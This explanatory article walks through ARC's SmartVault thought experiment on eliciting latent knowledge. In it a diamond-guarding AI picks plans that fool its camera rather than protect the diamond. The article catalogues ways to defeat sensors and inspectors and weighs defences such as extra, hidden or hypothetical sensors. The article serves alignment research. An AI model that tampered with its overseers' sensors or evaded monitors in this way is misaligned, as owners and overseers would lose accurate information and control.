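# The SmartVault: a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond and can fool the camera

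## The vault, its camera and the AI that runs it

The SmartVault is a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that studies how to make powerful AI systems do what their builders intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a long technical report published that December, opens with it.

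Suppose engineers train a model to predict what cameras will show, then have a computer search for actions whose predicted footage people like. Some of those actions will produce pleasing footage by interfering with the camera. A model that predicts such footage correctly presumably contains the information that the camera no longer shows the room, but it outputs only the footage, which looks fine. The report is about one problem, which is how to train the model to reveal that information too. ARC calls this "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, because the knowledge is inside the model but doesn't appear in the footage. ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report* (2021), describes the core difficulty as learning how to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

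The vault turns this into a question anyone can follow: is the diamond still in the room? The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for solutions in January and February 2022, and its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. Christiano and colleagues at ARC call the scenario a "simplified caricature" and claim only that it captures a difficulty they expect to meet as AI systems grow more capable and take on important decisions.

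### The parts of the machine

A diamond sits on a pedestal in a room filmed by a camera, and somebody may try to steal it. The building is full of actuators, which are devices that an AI can operate, such as doors, traps and robotic arms. The right combination of them could stop even a very sophisticated robbery, but the owner doesn't know how to combine them, so the owner lets the AI control them. A plan is a sequence of actuator commands that the AI could carry out (ARC calls this an "action sequence").

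The AI's main component is the predictor, a learned model that takes the footage so far and a candidate plan, and forecasts what the camera will show if the AI carries out that plan. The forecast is a set of possible videos with a probability for each. It describes only what the camera will show, not the diamond itself.

People then watch predicted footage and rate it good if the diamond is on the pedestal and bad if the pedestal is empty. There are far too many plans for people to watch the footage for each. Even a hypothetical vault with only ten devices, each either on or off at ten successive moments, would allow 2 to the power of 100 plans, a number with 31 digits. So the engineers train a second model to predict the ratings people would give, and use it in their place.

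The last part is a search. It goes through candidate plans, gets the predicted footage for each from the predictor and the predicted rating from the second model, and picks the plan with the best result. The AI then carries that plan out. If *v* stands for a possible video, the score of a plan is

score(plan) = sum over all *v* of [ probability of *v* given the plan × predicted rating of *v* ].

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications. Their AI issues all its commands at once and then waits, whereas a real one would act, observe and plan again. They also ask the reader to imagine a brute-force search through every plan, whereas a real system would use additional learned models to choose which plans to consider. They think neither simplification changes the basic picture.

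They note in a footnote that their design is what Tom Everitt and colleagues call "current RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function). The search scores each plan with the current rating model, and later ratings don't affect the score. The AI therefore gains nothing from a plan to bribe the raters next week or rewrite the rating software. This prevents one familiar failure, but the AI can still gain by fooling the camera, because the current model rates plans by their predicted footage.

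Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) described nearly the same setup before the SmartVault did, but set it in the wider world rather than in one room. An AI sees the world through cameras, a model predicts what those cameras will show, people evaluate the predicted videos, and a search looks for plans that seem good to them. The story ends with a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to show the cameras convincing fake scenes.

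### Rating the outcome without following the plan

The people in this set-up never approve a plan on its merits. They could do so for a simple plan, such as shutting the door when a stranger walks in, but most of the useful plans are too complicated. A plan may send many commands to many devices, and the purpose of any one command may depend on what many others do later. In Christiano's earlier version, an AI might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody understands, then send an email that looks routine but brings in an attacker from outside. A person could read that whole plan without finding anything to object to.

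People can easily understand an outcome, such as whether the diamond is in the room, however strange the events that led to it. The engineers therefore ask people to judge results and leave the means to the machine. This is a sensible division of labour, but its weakness is that the raters see only a prediction of what the camera will show, and they have to trust that the image matches the room.

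Readers of the report reasonably asked why anyone would build a vault that no person could run, since one could forbid the AI any plan that people cannot follow. ARC answers that if searching through incomprehensible plans is very effective, somebody will have a strong competitive incentive to do it and may go ahead despite the risk. ARC would rather find a way to make that kind of search safe than rely on everyone to abstain.

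### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the predictor is accurate and the raters give 1 to footage that shows the diamond on its pedestal and 0 to any other footage. A skilled robber is on the way, and the search has two plans left to compare.

Under the first plan, the AI drops the robber through a trapdoor. This works 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the robber escapes with the diamond and the camera shows an empty pedestal.

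Under the second plan, the AI uses a robotic arm to place a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The camera then shows a diamond 99% of the time, whatever happens in the room. The other 1% of the time, the arm slips and the screen goes dark. This plan does nothing to stop the robber, but the robber might still fail through clumsiness, so suppose the diamond survives 30% of the time.

| Plan | Camera shows a diamond | Score | Diamond is really safe |
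|---|---|---|---|
| Trap the robber | 90% | 0.90 | 90% |
| Cover the lens with a photograph | 99% | 0.99 | 30% |

The search picks the second plan because 0.99 is more than 0.90. No component of the machine computes the last column, so the search would make the same choice if the 30% were zero.

This is sensor tampering, which means causing a sensor to give the reading that a good outcome would produce when that outcome has not occurred. A photograph is only the crudest method. The AI can do this without malice and without any concept of the owner as someone to fool. Its search ranks plans by a number that people meant to track the diamond's safety. The number does so for the plans they had in mind, since an ordinary plan shows a diamond on camera only by keeping one in the room. But the search also covers plans they did not have in mind, and some of those can score well without keeping the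 diamond safe.

If the AI covers the lens with the photograph and also sets the trap, the diamond is safe at least 90% of the time. This is far better for the owner than covering the lens alone, but the score is still 0.99 because the camera films the photograph either way. Protecting the diamond therefore adds nothing to the score, and the search would drop the trap if setting it made the arm even slightly more likely to slip.

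A better predictor doesn't help either. A weak one might never have learned that a photograph in front of the lens changes the camera's picture. It would predict an empty pedestal for the photograph plan, and the search would pass that plan over. The failure appears when the predictor becomes good enough to predict that the trick will work. Harder robberies also make the search more likely to choose the photograph. If the best trap stops a thief only half the time, the trap plan's score falls to 0.50, while the photograph plan's score stays the same.

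### What the robber is for

The main worry in the scenario seemed to one reader in the contest's discussion thread to be that the AI would fool its owners, but many people take the scenario to be about a cunning thief. The reader reported that a whole group had been confused because they saw the robber as the adversary. If the robber puts up the screen that hides the theft, it was also unclear whether the robber and the AI were supposed to be working together. The reader suggested a story without a thief, in which a "SmartFabricator" that arranges carbon atoms into diamonds might instead make a fake diamond or a screen to put in front of the camera. A reply in the thread said that the two stories are basically the same, and that one can picture the vault itself putting up the screen to conceal that it let the diamond go.

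The optimisation that worries ARC is the AI's own choice of plan. Christiano and colleagues describe the danger as having to protect the diamond from the SmartVault AI itself. The thief is in the story to make honest success difficult. Without a thief, the AI could do nothing and score a perfect 1, so it would gain nothing by tampering.

Some of the confusion comes from ARC's report, because in parts of it the robber tampers with the camera. The same logic applies there, and the AI and the robber don't need to be working together. Suppose the predictor forecasts that the robber, if left alone, will hang a picture in front of the lens on the way out. Leaving the robber alone then has excellent predicted footage, so the search will rank that plan above an honest attempt at an arrest that might fail on camera. The robber acts for their own reasons, and the AI picks a plan under which those actions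 produce good footage.

### The worst-case standard

Christiano wrote in *My research methodology*, about the older version of the story, that he thought a system like this was pretty likely to fake its camera eventually, but that this was far from certain and might take a long time. ARC mainly uses the scenario to test proposed remedies. Under its worst-case standard, a method fails if it doesn't work in even one coherent, possible case, however unlikely.

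ARC applies the standard through a game with two roles, both of which one researcher can play. The builder proposes a way of training the AI, such as training an added part to answer questions about the vault. The breaker describes a situation in which that training goes wrong, including how the predictor works inside, what the people know, and what bad behaviour the training would produce. The builder can ask for more detail and look for a contradiction. If there is one, the breaker must describe another situation; otherwise, the builder must propose another method.

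So the breaker's stories can be outlandish, but they must be possible. Christiano gives an example of his own that broke this rule. To argue against a method he was considering, he had imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating the world atom by atom. Then he saw that the AI's computer is itself part of the world, and no computer can run a detailed simulation that includes itself. He replaced the atoms with a model that is simpler than physics but still foreign to human ways of thinking, and the method faced the same difficulty again.

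A method also fails if it makes the AI much more expensive or much less capable, because competitors would build the cheaper, riskier system. The breaker has to show a clear failure, such as a thief swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original. ARC leaves aside puzzles about what counts as the same diamond, such as when its atoms are replaced one at a time with new carbon over many years.

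The report's main reason for requiring a method to work in every plausible case is that a method that depends on people being able to outsmart the AI may work well until systems reach roughly human ability, then fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no chance to develop a replacement. It is also quicker to think of one story in which a method fails than to find out by experiment how it usually behaves. And a method that must work in every case must also work in very simple imaginary ones, which are easy to reason about. Christiano put the chance of finding a method that survives every plausible story at 25–50%. He expected the search to be worthwhile even if it found no such method, because it would probably reveal simple cases in which failure seems unavoidable, and those would show where the difficulty lies.

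The breaker's stories describe what could happen, but readers can easily mistake them for forecasts. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* discusses a related case, the idea that an AI trained by reward might seize control of its own reward signal. It notes that readers of the literature could understandably think researchers are confident this will happen, when the actual claim is that the reward signal alone cannot rule it out.

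A commenter on that essay thought the trouble went deeper than misreading. The commenter argued that people who keep assuming each speculative danger in turn end up considering only a small, contorted set of solutions, out of touch with the real problem. In the commenter's example, which also involves a diamond, an AI is rewarded for approaching one. Whether it comes to pursue diamonds or the reward depends on details of training that people could study, but a breaker's story may lead them to abandon this simple approach before anyone has done so. The essay's author replied that the builder is free to answer a story with this sort of argument, and that if people treat every story as decisive, they may be playing the game badly.

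The commenter has a point about where to spend effort, and Christiano would grant part of it. He wanted experiments to continue alongside the theory, and thought there was an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter. But the objection doesn't refute ARC's verdicts if they are read narrowly. When ARC says that a defence of the vault fails, it means that the defence isn't guaranteed to work, even though it might protect the diamond every time it is used.

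## Ways to make the camera show a missing diamond

A guaranteed defence of the vault would have to handle every way of making the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. One way is to put a photograph over the lens. Christiano and colleagues mention many others, some in the appendices and footnotes of their report, and other writers have added variations. The tricks differ in what they interfere with and how easily a person could notice them.

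### What counts as sensor tampering

Sensor tampering, as defined earlier, is a falsely good reading that a person or the AI has caused. In the short retelling of the vault in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, for example, either the robber or the AI might tamper with the cameras.

Taken loosely, the definition of tampering also covers replacing the diamond with a replica, but ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* mentions people who tamper with the cameras separately from people who swap in a fake diamond. In the strict sense, tampering interferes somewhere between the pedestal and the reading, while a replica changes only what is on the pedestal. If someone removed the replica, the camera would show an empty pedestal, whereas a camera with a photograph over its lens would keep showing a diamond whatever was removed. Either way, the owner loses the diamond and the footage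 gets the same rating, so a defence has to deal with both.

A sensor fault can also give a false picture. If the camera happens to freeze a second before a theft, it will go on showing the diamond afterwards. This is not tampering, because neither the AI nor the robber caused the freeze. Christiano and colleagues point out that when something breaks the normal link between a scene and its image, the image could look like almost anything, and it looks normal only because somebody worked to make it so. A camera that fails by itself is therefore far more likely to show a black screen than a convincing diamond. The frozen frame is an exception because the camera already had a picture of the diamond.

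A plan can exploit a fault without causing it. Suppose the predictor forecasts that the camera will freeze at noon, and the search finds a plan that only delays the robber until then. Strictly speaking, the AI has not tampered with anything, but the search would rank this plan above a risky attempt at an arrest, for the same reason it ranks the photograph highly.

People can also misread an accurate picture. A tired viewer might mistake a reflection on the bare pedestal for the diamond. The camera has still recorded the loss, so a second viewer could notice it in the same footage.

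### Where the chain can break

Light from the pedestal enters the lens, the camera turns it into data, the data travel to a screen, and a person looks at the screen and forms a belief. The table covers cases where the real diamond is gone and somebody has interfered with one link in this chain. It shows what each later link then contains.

| Interference with | On the pedestal | Light at the lens | Data leaving the camera | Footage on the screen | Judge's belief |
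|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object | Fake diamond | Diamond | Diamond | Diamond | Diamond |
| The light | Empty | Diamond | Diamond | Diamond | Diamond |
| The device | Empty | Empty | Diamond | Diamond | Diamond |
| The transmission | Empty | Empty | Empty | Diamond | Diamond |
| The judge | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Diamond |

Wherever the table has "empty", anyone who inspected that link could discover the theft. The judges have only the footage and the plan, so a physical trace elsewhere in the building helps them only if it also appears in one of them.

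Someone could swap the diamond for a replica, a possibility Christiano and colleagues raise when they first explain how the vault could go wrong. The camera would then give an accurate, live picture of a fake stone, and a technician who checked the lens, the software and the cable would find nothing wrong. The evidence would be in the stone, which may differ from a diamond in weight or hardness, and in the swap itself, which has to happen in front of a running camera unless it can be done between two frames.

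An appendix to ARC's report applies the same idea to footage of people who seem safe and happy. The figures on camera might be automata built to look human, actors trained to look happy, or even the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In this last version, the camera shows the right people, but the reason they behave as they do has changed.

One way to fool the camera is to change the light that reaches it. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a thief who tapes a photo of the diamond to the front of the lens. The AI in his version learns by trial and error over millions of simulated robberies, rather than by searching through plans as ARC's does. A human observer mistakes the photo for the diamond and rates the episode as good, so training pushes the AI towards helping thieves tape up photos.

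Christiano and colleagues use a fake screen for the same purpose, and their appendix describes a camera pointed at a moving picture. In all these versions the camera works properly. The trace of the trick is a solid object near the lens. A still photograph also doesn't change when the lamps dim or somebody crosses the room. A moving picture is more convincing, but somebody has to keep it matched to what the judges expect to see.

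**The device.** The lens has a clear view of an empty pedestal, but the picture is corrupted inside the camera. ARC's appendix mentions failed photodetectors, the parts that turn light into electrical signals. That failure alone would probably produce a dark or garbled image, so a tamperer would also have to add an image of the diamond. Elsewhere in ARC's report, a person operating the vault exploits a weakness in the camera's software. The camera's output data still shows the diamond, but the tampering leaves traces in the camera's code, memory or circuits. It may also leave traces in the plan, which must contain the commands that altered them.

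The first worry on ARC's list is that the data in the dataset might not come from the camera at all. They could come from an old recording played in a loop, or from another camera pointed at another stone. Alexander imagines the AI stumbling on a way to manipulate the images it sends through the camera, which could happen inside the device or on the line. If only the line is affected, the camera still produces true pictures of the empty pedestal, and anyone who could compare them with the footage on the screen would see the mismatch. A loop also repeats itself, and a recording cannot react to anything new in the room. *Improving the Security of Visual Challenges*, a paper on real surveillance cameras, proposes exploiting that inability to react by placing a physical challenge, such as a QR code on a display, in the camera's view and verifying the response in the video.

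**The judge.** People can serve as sensors too. Christiano and colleagues suggest having an inspector visit the vault and write a report on what is there. They worry most that the vault, probably with help from other AI systems, would incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself. This would produce a false report and leave an injured or missing person as evidence of the tampering. In the vault as ARC describes it, a forged report would not raise a plan's score, because the score depends on predicted footage. Forging the report would be useful only if the owner started to rely on it, and even then somebody would also have to fake the footage to match.

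The vault might instead leave the inspector alive and interfere with their mind. In ARC's example, Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he answers "Paris", but the part of his brain that recalls such facts is gone, and a tiny machine in its place computes the answer and drives his neurons. Christiano and colleagues think it would be plainly wrong to say that Bob gave this answer because he learned it at school. An inspector who said "the diamond is there" because of such a machine would likewise be a compromised sensor. ARC is less concerned if similar machines influence Bob to say "7" when he picks a number between 1 and 10. People never had a better explanation for that choice than chance, so ARC would accept "randomness" as the explanation.

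### The screen that rips

Some tricks work for a while and then fail. In ARC's example, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves. Long afterwards, when the robber is far away, the screen rips, and people watching the footage can see that the diamond was stolen.

The diamond was already gone before the screen ripped. The rip shows the judges that at least some of the earlier frames they took for pictures of a diamond were pictures of a screen. They may still not know when the diamond was stolen, because the screen hid the theft.

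People rate predicted footage before the AI acts, so they can see this clue in time, whereas a guard watching live would see it too late. If the forecast runs past the moment when the screen rips, they can reject the plan while the diamond is still on its pedestal, but they will approve it if the forecast ends before then.

So a longer forecast helps by ruling out fakes that fall apart within it, but it also steers the search toward more durable ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast covers one hour and that a flimsy screen has a 20% chance of ripping in that time. If everything else goes well, a plan with that screen scores 0.80 and loses to the honest trap from the earlier example, which scores 0.90. A sturdier screen with only a 1% chance of ripping scores 0.99 and wins. Extending the forecast to a day would lower the sturdier screen's score, and the honest trap might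 then win unless the AI could find an even sturdier screen.

Christiano and colleagues also use the story to distinguish two ways of answering questions about the vault, which they want to train an added part of the AI to do. The rip makes the difference visible. If this part answers based on what happened to the diamond, it can say that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. If it answers based on what people will end up believing, it has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will reveal the robber.

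### How hard the tampering is to notice

Interference at any link in the chain can be crude or subtle. A screen may hang crooked in plain view or match the room perfectly. The judges care whether they could recognise the trick from the footage and the plan, and ARC's examples vary widely in how easy this is.

Some attempts to tamper with the camera would be easy to detect. ARC supposes that a weak AI running the vault might sometimes try to tamper, but only in ways that the evaluators would spot at once. For example, a robotic arm might wave a photograph about before pressing it against the lens. People can label such episodes with confidence, so they are useful as training material.

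Tampering is harder to spot when it is visible only to someone who checks for the particular weakness. ARC imagines a trusted person who operates the vault by hand and tries to fool a second person who watches. The camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and makes a plan that exploits number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that anybody has used them, and concludes that all is well. If the observer's three ideas were drawn at random from the hundred, they would include number 9 only 3% of the time.

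The observer in this story has all the knowledge needed to understand the trick if the operator explained it, and could find it by checking all hundred vulnerabilities. But Christiano and colleagues note that there are usually far too many possibilities to list. If the operator encrypts some text, an observer of exactly the same intelligence could need an exponentially long time to work out what it was. The observer would be unable to detect a trick of that kind in practice, despite understanding every idea in it.

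The most extreme kind of tampering is invisible to anyone who doesn't know the relevant physics. ARC's example is an attack that uses a fact about transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, to corrupt the computer's working memory under conditions that look innocent to a human. The AI understands the physics involved but people do not, so ARC can't say what the fact is. A complete checklist of known weaknesses would not help, because it would not include this one. A human operator might happen to issue the same commands, but only by luck, and would be surprised by the result.

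This last kind of tampering is fully undetectable, because even careful judges cannot recognise it from the footage and the plan. ARC therefore cannot rely on trained observers or honest operators to answer every case correctly. The example counts under ARC's worst-case standard as long as an AI could learn some physics before people do.

People may also notice a clue without being able to interpret it. In ARC's example, across some set of situations, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time. Some of the AI's plans, however, repeatedly access one location in memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and so begin an attack on the camera. For these plans, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and about a 50% chance that the diamond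 looks safe.

People can see the repeated memory access in the plan, but they don't know what it does, so they would expect good footage about 2% of the time. When the predicted chance of good footage is 50%, they can tell that the memory access somehow helps, but not whether it protects the diamond or fakes the picture. Someone who reasoned back from the good footage would split the 50% evenly, with a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe. The predictor's figures are 49% for tampering and 1% for a safe diamond.

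The owner could forbid every plan that contains the suspicious pattern. In ARC's example, this would rule out very few good plans, because plans with the pattern hardly ever protect the diamond. But for all the owner knows, the ban might rule out the best defence the vault has found. Clues like this pattern can justify suspicion well before anyone can explain them.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

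Suppose the AI moves the diamond to a locked room next door and sets up a mirror so that the camera shows it as if it were still on the pedestal. The camera is still recording light from the real diamond, so if a thief took it from the next room, it would vanish from the footage. Under the definition, whether this is tampering depends on which outcome the owner wants the camera to track. If the owner wants the diamond on the pedestal, that outcome has not occurred and the mirror has produced a false reading. If the owner only wants the diamond to stay in the building, the outcome is good and the picture is wrong only about the location.

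In a feed that runs one minute late, each frame was accurate when the camera took it. But if a thief takes the diamond at noon, the screen still shows it until 12:01, so the reading is false for that minute. An AI that introduced the delay has tampered during that minute and at no other time. The error would hardly matter over a day of footage, but it would matter a great deal if the footage that people rate ended thirty seconds after noon. Ordinary network lag can have the same effect, and then it is a sensor fault.

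Suppose the AI leaves a replica beside the real diamond. The footage is still accurate, because the diamond is there and the camera shows it. If one of the stones then disappears, people who can't tell them apart will see that something has gone, but they won't know whether it was the diamond or a piece of glass. If the real stone was just outside the frame when it disappeared, they won't even know that anything has gone. Covering the lens with a picture of the diamond while the real one is still safe is similar. The camera becomes useless as evidence, but the picture happens to match the facts until somebody takes the stone. ARC's argument against one proposed defence uses a robber who tampers first and decides later whether to steal.

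ARC's breaker has to show a clear failure, in which the AI gives a wrong answer about something concrete even though it understands the question and has the information to answer it correctly. For example, the AI clearly fails if it says that the diamond is still in the room after somebody has swapped it for a convincing fake. Christiano and colleagues don't argue from cases like the mirror, because somebody could defend the AI's answer there by quibbling over words.

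Many border cases become clearer when we ask what happened to the object. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who secretly replaces a chair, one tiny piece at a time, between 7:05 and 7:06. People can argue about whether it is still the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. They treat a strawberry that an AI builds from scratch similarly. They don't expect a method to decide whether it is really a strawberry, but they do expect the method to distinguish it from one picked from a plant.

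ARC considers only clear cases, partly because every method examined in its report already fails in at least one of them. It would count a method that failed only in debatable cases as significant progress. ARC also thinks that clear answers might be enough to use powerful AI safely. It argues that if it ever becomes debatable whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

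This restriction leaves out some forms of influence that could do real harm. In one of ARC's examples, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to have more paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes their time to making them. No sensor ever gives a false reading, and the viewer, looking back, sees nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues accept that the methods they are exploring probably wouldn't flag this. They hope to handle it separately, by comparing the viewer with the many possible versions of the same person who saw a different advertisement and never came to care about paperclips, but they say that finding out whether the idea is viable will take much more work.

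## Whether more or better sensors would solve the problem

The judges rate predicted footage from one camera, so an obvious remedy is to add more sensors. Most tricks leave something out of place in the building, and a sensor in the right spot could detect it. If a robotic arm holds a photograph in front of the first camera, a second camera on the far wall will show the arm, the photograph and the empty pedestal.

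To use the second camera, the engineers would train the predictor to forecast its footage too and have people rate both videos together. In the earlier example, the photograph plan's score would fall from 0.99 to almost zero, and the search would choose the trap. But the search would now favour any plan that looks good on both cameras, including plans that fool both.

### Cameras that watch each other

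Christiano and colleagues suggest installing many cameras that watch each other, so that it is hard to tamper with all of them at once. An arm that reaches for one camera appears in another's footage. More cameras also make it harder to swap the diamond for a replica. If one camera takes a frame every 40 milliseconds, a very fast machine has 40 milliseconds to make the swap unseen. Four such cameras taking their frames in turn would leave it only 10.

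ARC thinks setting up many independent sensors would be sensible, but gives two reasons for not relying on them. One is that they may stop working once a sophisticated enough system carries out complex enough plans, so they don't meet the worst-case standard.

The size of the search makes this easier to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vault has four sensors and that 1% of all plans would fool any one of them. If the sensors are independent, a plan that fools one is no more likely than any other plan to fool the next. The share of plans that fool all four is then

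0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001,

or one plan in 100 million. An owner who picked a plan at random could ignore that risk. But a search over a billion plans should expect to meet ten plans that fool all four sensors, and the chance that it meets none is only about 1 in 22,000. If the best honest plan scores 0.90 and these ten score close to 1, the search will pick one of the ten.

Adding more sensors helps as long as they are independent. A fifth sensor would cut the expected number of plans that fool every sensor from ten to 0.1. The earlier vault, with ten devices and ten moments, has 2 to the power of 100 plans, and sixteen sensors would cut the expected number that fool them all to about 0.01. But a vault with a hundred devices and a hundred moments would need more than 1,500 sensors to bring that number below one.

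The sensors probably don't fail independently, though, because some tricks fool many of them at once. A good replica fools every camera in the room. If one plan in 10,000 places such a replica on the pedestal, a billion plans will include 100,000 that fool all the cameras, however many there are. Cameras may also share a power supply, a recorder or a network cable, and a plan that corrupts a shared recorder can falsify the footage without tampering with any camera.

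Selecting plans for how they look creates a further problem, even if the sensors fail independently of one another in a plan picked at random. A plan that fooled one sensor while another showed an empty pedestal would get a poor rating, so it would not reach the top of the list. Among the highest-scoring plans, therefore, any plan that fools one sensor almost certainly fools them all.

Agreement between the sensors is therefore weaker evidence that the diamond is safe when the owner chooses a plan by its score. Suppose the billion plans include ten million honest ones that each stop the robber half the time. If the owner tried a plan at random and all four sensors showed a diamond, an honest success would be about 500,000 times more likely than a trick. If the owner instead carries out the top-scoring plan and sees the same readings, the diamond is probably gone.

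ARC's other reason is that continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI would be dangerous and unstable. Christiano and colleagues would rather avoid a world in which powerful AI systems look for plans to fool people and withhold critical information. This objection applies even if the sensors work. Banks keep up with burglars by buying better locks, but they don't also train the burglars. The vault's owner would be improving both sides, because a better predictor also makes the search better at fooling the new cameras.

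### Sensors that are harder to fool

The owner could measure something that is hard to fake instead of adding more cameras. A reader in the contest's discussion thread suggested lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. A photograph held a few centimetres from the sensor would read as a few centimetres away, not as far away as the pedestal. The same reader suggested a lamp at the side of the room that lights up when the camera takes a picture. The owner would compare images with the lamp on and off against images taken when the diamond was known to be in place. A flat picture would not sparkle, and a glass copy would bend the light differently from a diamond.

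Better sensors, such as lidar, would defeat the tricks they were designed to detect. The AI would then have to use a copy of the diamond with the right optical properties, or tamper with the data after it leaves the sensor. A lidar unit sends its measurements down a cable as numbers, and an AI that can change those numbers doesn't need to fake the reflections.

Itamar Curiel proposed protecting the sensor data with cryptography. A small chip on the diamond would constantly send a timestamped signal with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The AI would have to keep the chip active, ideally by keeping the diamond safe in the vault. It couldn't pass off a looped recording or a forged message as the real signal, because the recording would have old timestamps and the forgery would lack a valid signature.

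Another participant replied that a thief could detach the chip, leave it in the vault and take the diamond. If the chip was too firmly attached, the thief could use a diamond cutter to slice off the part with the chip and steal the rest. Curiel suggested putting chips on every side, or using a chip so fragile that the cutter's vibrations would break it. More complex chips could check that nothing had come within ten centimetres of the diamond, or that the weight on the pedestal was exactly right. Curiel thought that enough engineering could make a successful deception very unlikely.

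A reader outside ARC objected that treating the chip as tamper-proof assumes the conclusion. The hard case is undetectable tampering, and stipulating that it can't affect the chip removes the problem without solving it.

This objection refutes the claim that nobody can fake the chip's data, but it doesn't show that the chip is useless. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, so it would reveal tampering on the cable. It can't prove that the message is true. If someone replaces the diamond with a lump of the same weight, an accurate scale will report the expected weight and the chip will sign the report. The owner would have to protect the pedestal and the chip itself some other way.

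### A sensor that the AI is not trying to please

The AI gains nothing by fooling a sensor that doesn't affect its score. One proposal was therefore to install a second sensor on a closed circuit, keep it out of the AI's model of the vault, and monitor it secretly. If the camera showed a diamond while the hidden sensor showed an empty pedestal, the owner would know that the AI was tampering. Engineers test learned models similarly, by holding back some data during training and checking the finished model against it.

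That version reveals the theft only after it has happened. In a later variant, the predictor also forecasts the held-out sensor's readings, but the search scores plans only on the ordinary camera. People can then compare the two forecasts before the AI acts. Fooling the held-out sensor doesn't raise a plan's score, so if it takes any effort that could instead make fooling the camera more reliable, the search will choose a plan that fools only the camera.

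The AI might still fool the held-out sensor by accident. A screen placed near the pedestal could block two cameras even though only one affects the score. Accidental fooling becomes more likely as the owner adds ordinary cameras, because a replica may then be the simplest way to fool them all, and it would fool a held-out camera too. The check works better if the held-out sensor measures something else, such as weight or sound, so that fooling the cameras doesn't also fool it.

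An outside thief has different incentives from the AI and may want to fool every sensor. The variant's proposer suggested using earlier footage as the held-out data. If the diamond has a tiny flaw the thief doesn't know about, the picture on the thief's screen will lack it, and comparing that picture with the earlier footage will reveal the change. This fails if the thief copies the picture from the real diamond. It also fails if the screen was already up before the first footage, because there is then no true picture to compare against.

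The check also loses value with use. One critic called it a one-time precaution, because a team that keeps redesigning the system until the two sensors agree may end up with one that fools both. Another commenter thought the loss would be gradual. As an invented example, suppose a team thinks two situations are equally likely. In the good one, 80% of the systems it trains protect the diamond, 10% fool only the ordinary camera and 10% fool both sensors. In the bad one, the figures are 5%, 80% and 15%.

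| Result of the check | Chance that the passing system protects the diamond |
|---|---|
| First system passes | 77% |
| One fails, then one passes | 48% |
| Two fail, then one passes | 29% |

Each failure is evidence that the team is in the bad situation, where a system that passes is three times as likely to fool both sensors as to protect the diamond. These figures assume the team starts over after each failure. If it instead repairs whatever exposed the last system, a pass may be even weaker evidence that the diamond is safe. The critic accepted that there was nothing special about using the check once, but wanted teams to have a strong argument that their system is safe before running the check, and to treat any failure as a reason to start over.

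The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers another use for a held-out sensor. People would check its readings before labelling examples for the reporter, the added part of the AI that learns to answer questions about the vault. They would catch some tricks that the ordinary camera misses and so label the examples more accurately. ARC worries that the reporter could learn to predict the readings of all the sensors and answer with whatever a person would conclude from them. Such a reporter would do well in training but still be wrong whenever a trick fooled every sensor.

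To fool a hidden sensor, the AI would have to work out that the sensor exists. ARC thinks that could be easy. The AI might notice the sensor directly, or learn enough about the owner's past actions to guess where it is. If the AI weren't sure, it could still predict what the sensor would show and how a person would react.

### Predicting sensors that nobody has installed

Another proposal trains the model to predict what a sensor would show anywhere in the vault, including places with no actual sensor for the AI to find and disable. The engineers describe a sensor's placement with six numbers, three for its location and three for the direction it faces. They choose the numbers at random, install a sensor there, record its readings while the AI carries out a plan, and repeat this many times. The model learns to predict the readings from the plan and the six numbers. ARC calls such a model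 "Predict+".

People can then ask for the view from any position. If the photograph plan looks good from the usual camera, they can ask what a camera behind the pedestal would show. They can check thousands of positions this way without buying thousands of cameras, and the AI can't know in advance which positions they will choose.

The proposer then suggested adding a seventh input for whether the sensor detects light, sound or touch. Replacing that input with a written description would let people ask about sensors that nobody knows how to build. They could even describe a sensor that measures how likely the AI thinks it is that the diamond is present. The proposer admitted that this last step might only move the original problem elsewhere.

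A more practical extension is to search for "pivotal" sensors, which are extra sensors that would change people's verdict from "protected" to "stolen". For instance, two touch sensors might show that the robber weighed more when leaving than when entering, by exactly the weight of the diamond. The search relies on a second model that predicts what people would conclude from any set of readings. The proposal would limit the search to basic types of sensor, because a strange enough reading might change people's minds for a bad reason.

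The Alignment Research Center sees two ways that asking the model to predict data from an imaginary sensor could fail. In training, the model receives descriptions only of sensors that were actually installed. If it represents the vault in enough detail to identify which sensors exist, it may treat the description of an imaginary one as a false entry and predict whatever data would follow from somebody entering it. Training never required it to make predictions about a sensor it had identified as absent. If its predictions did assume that the sensor existed, despite strong evidence that it didn't, they might become very strange.

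The other failure can occur even if the model represents the hypothetical sensor correctly. Suppose the AI's plan is to search the building for sensors and tamper with any it finds. If there had been a camera behind the pedestal, the AI would have tampered with it too, so the correct prediction for that camera is a faked picture of a diamond.

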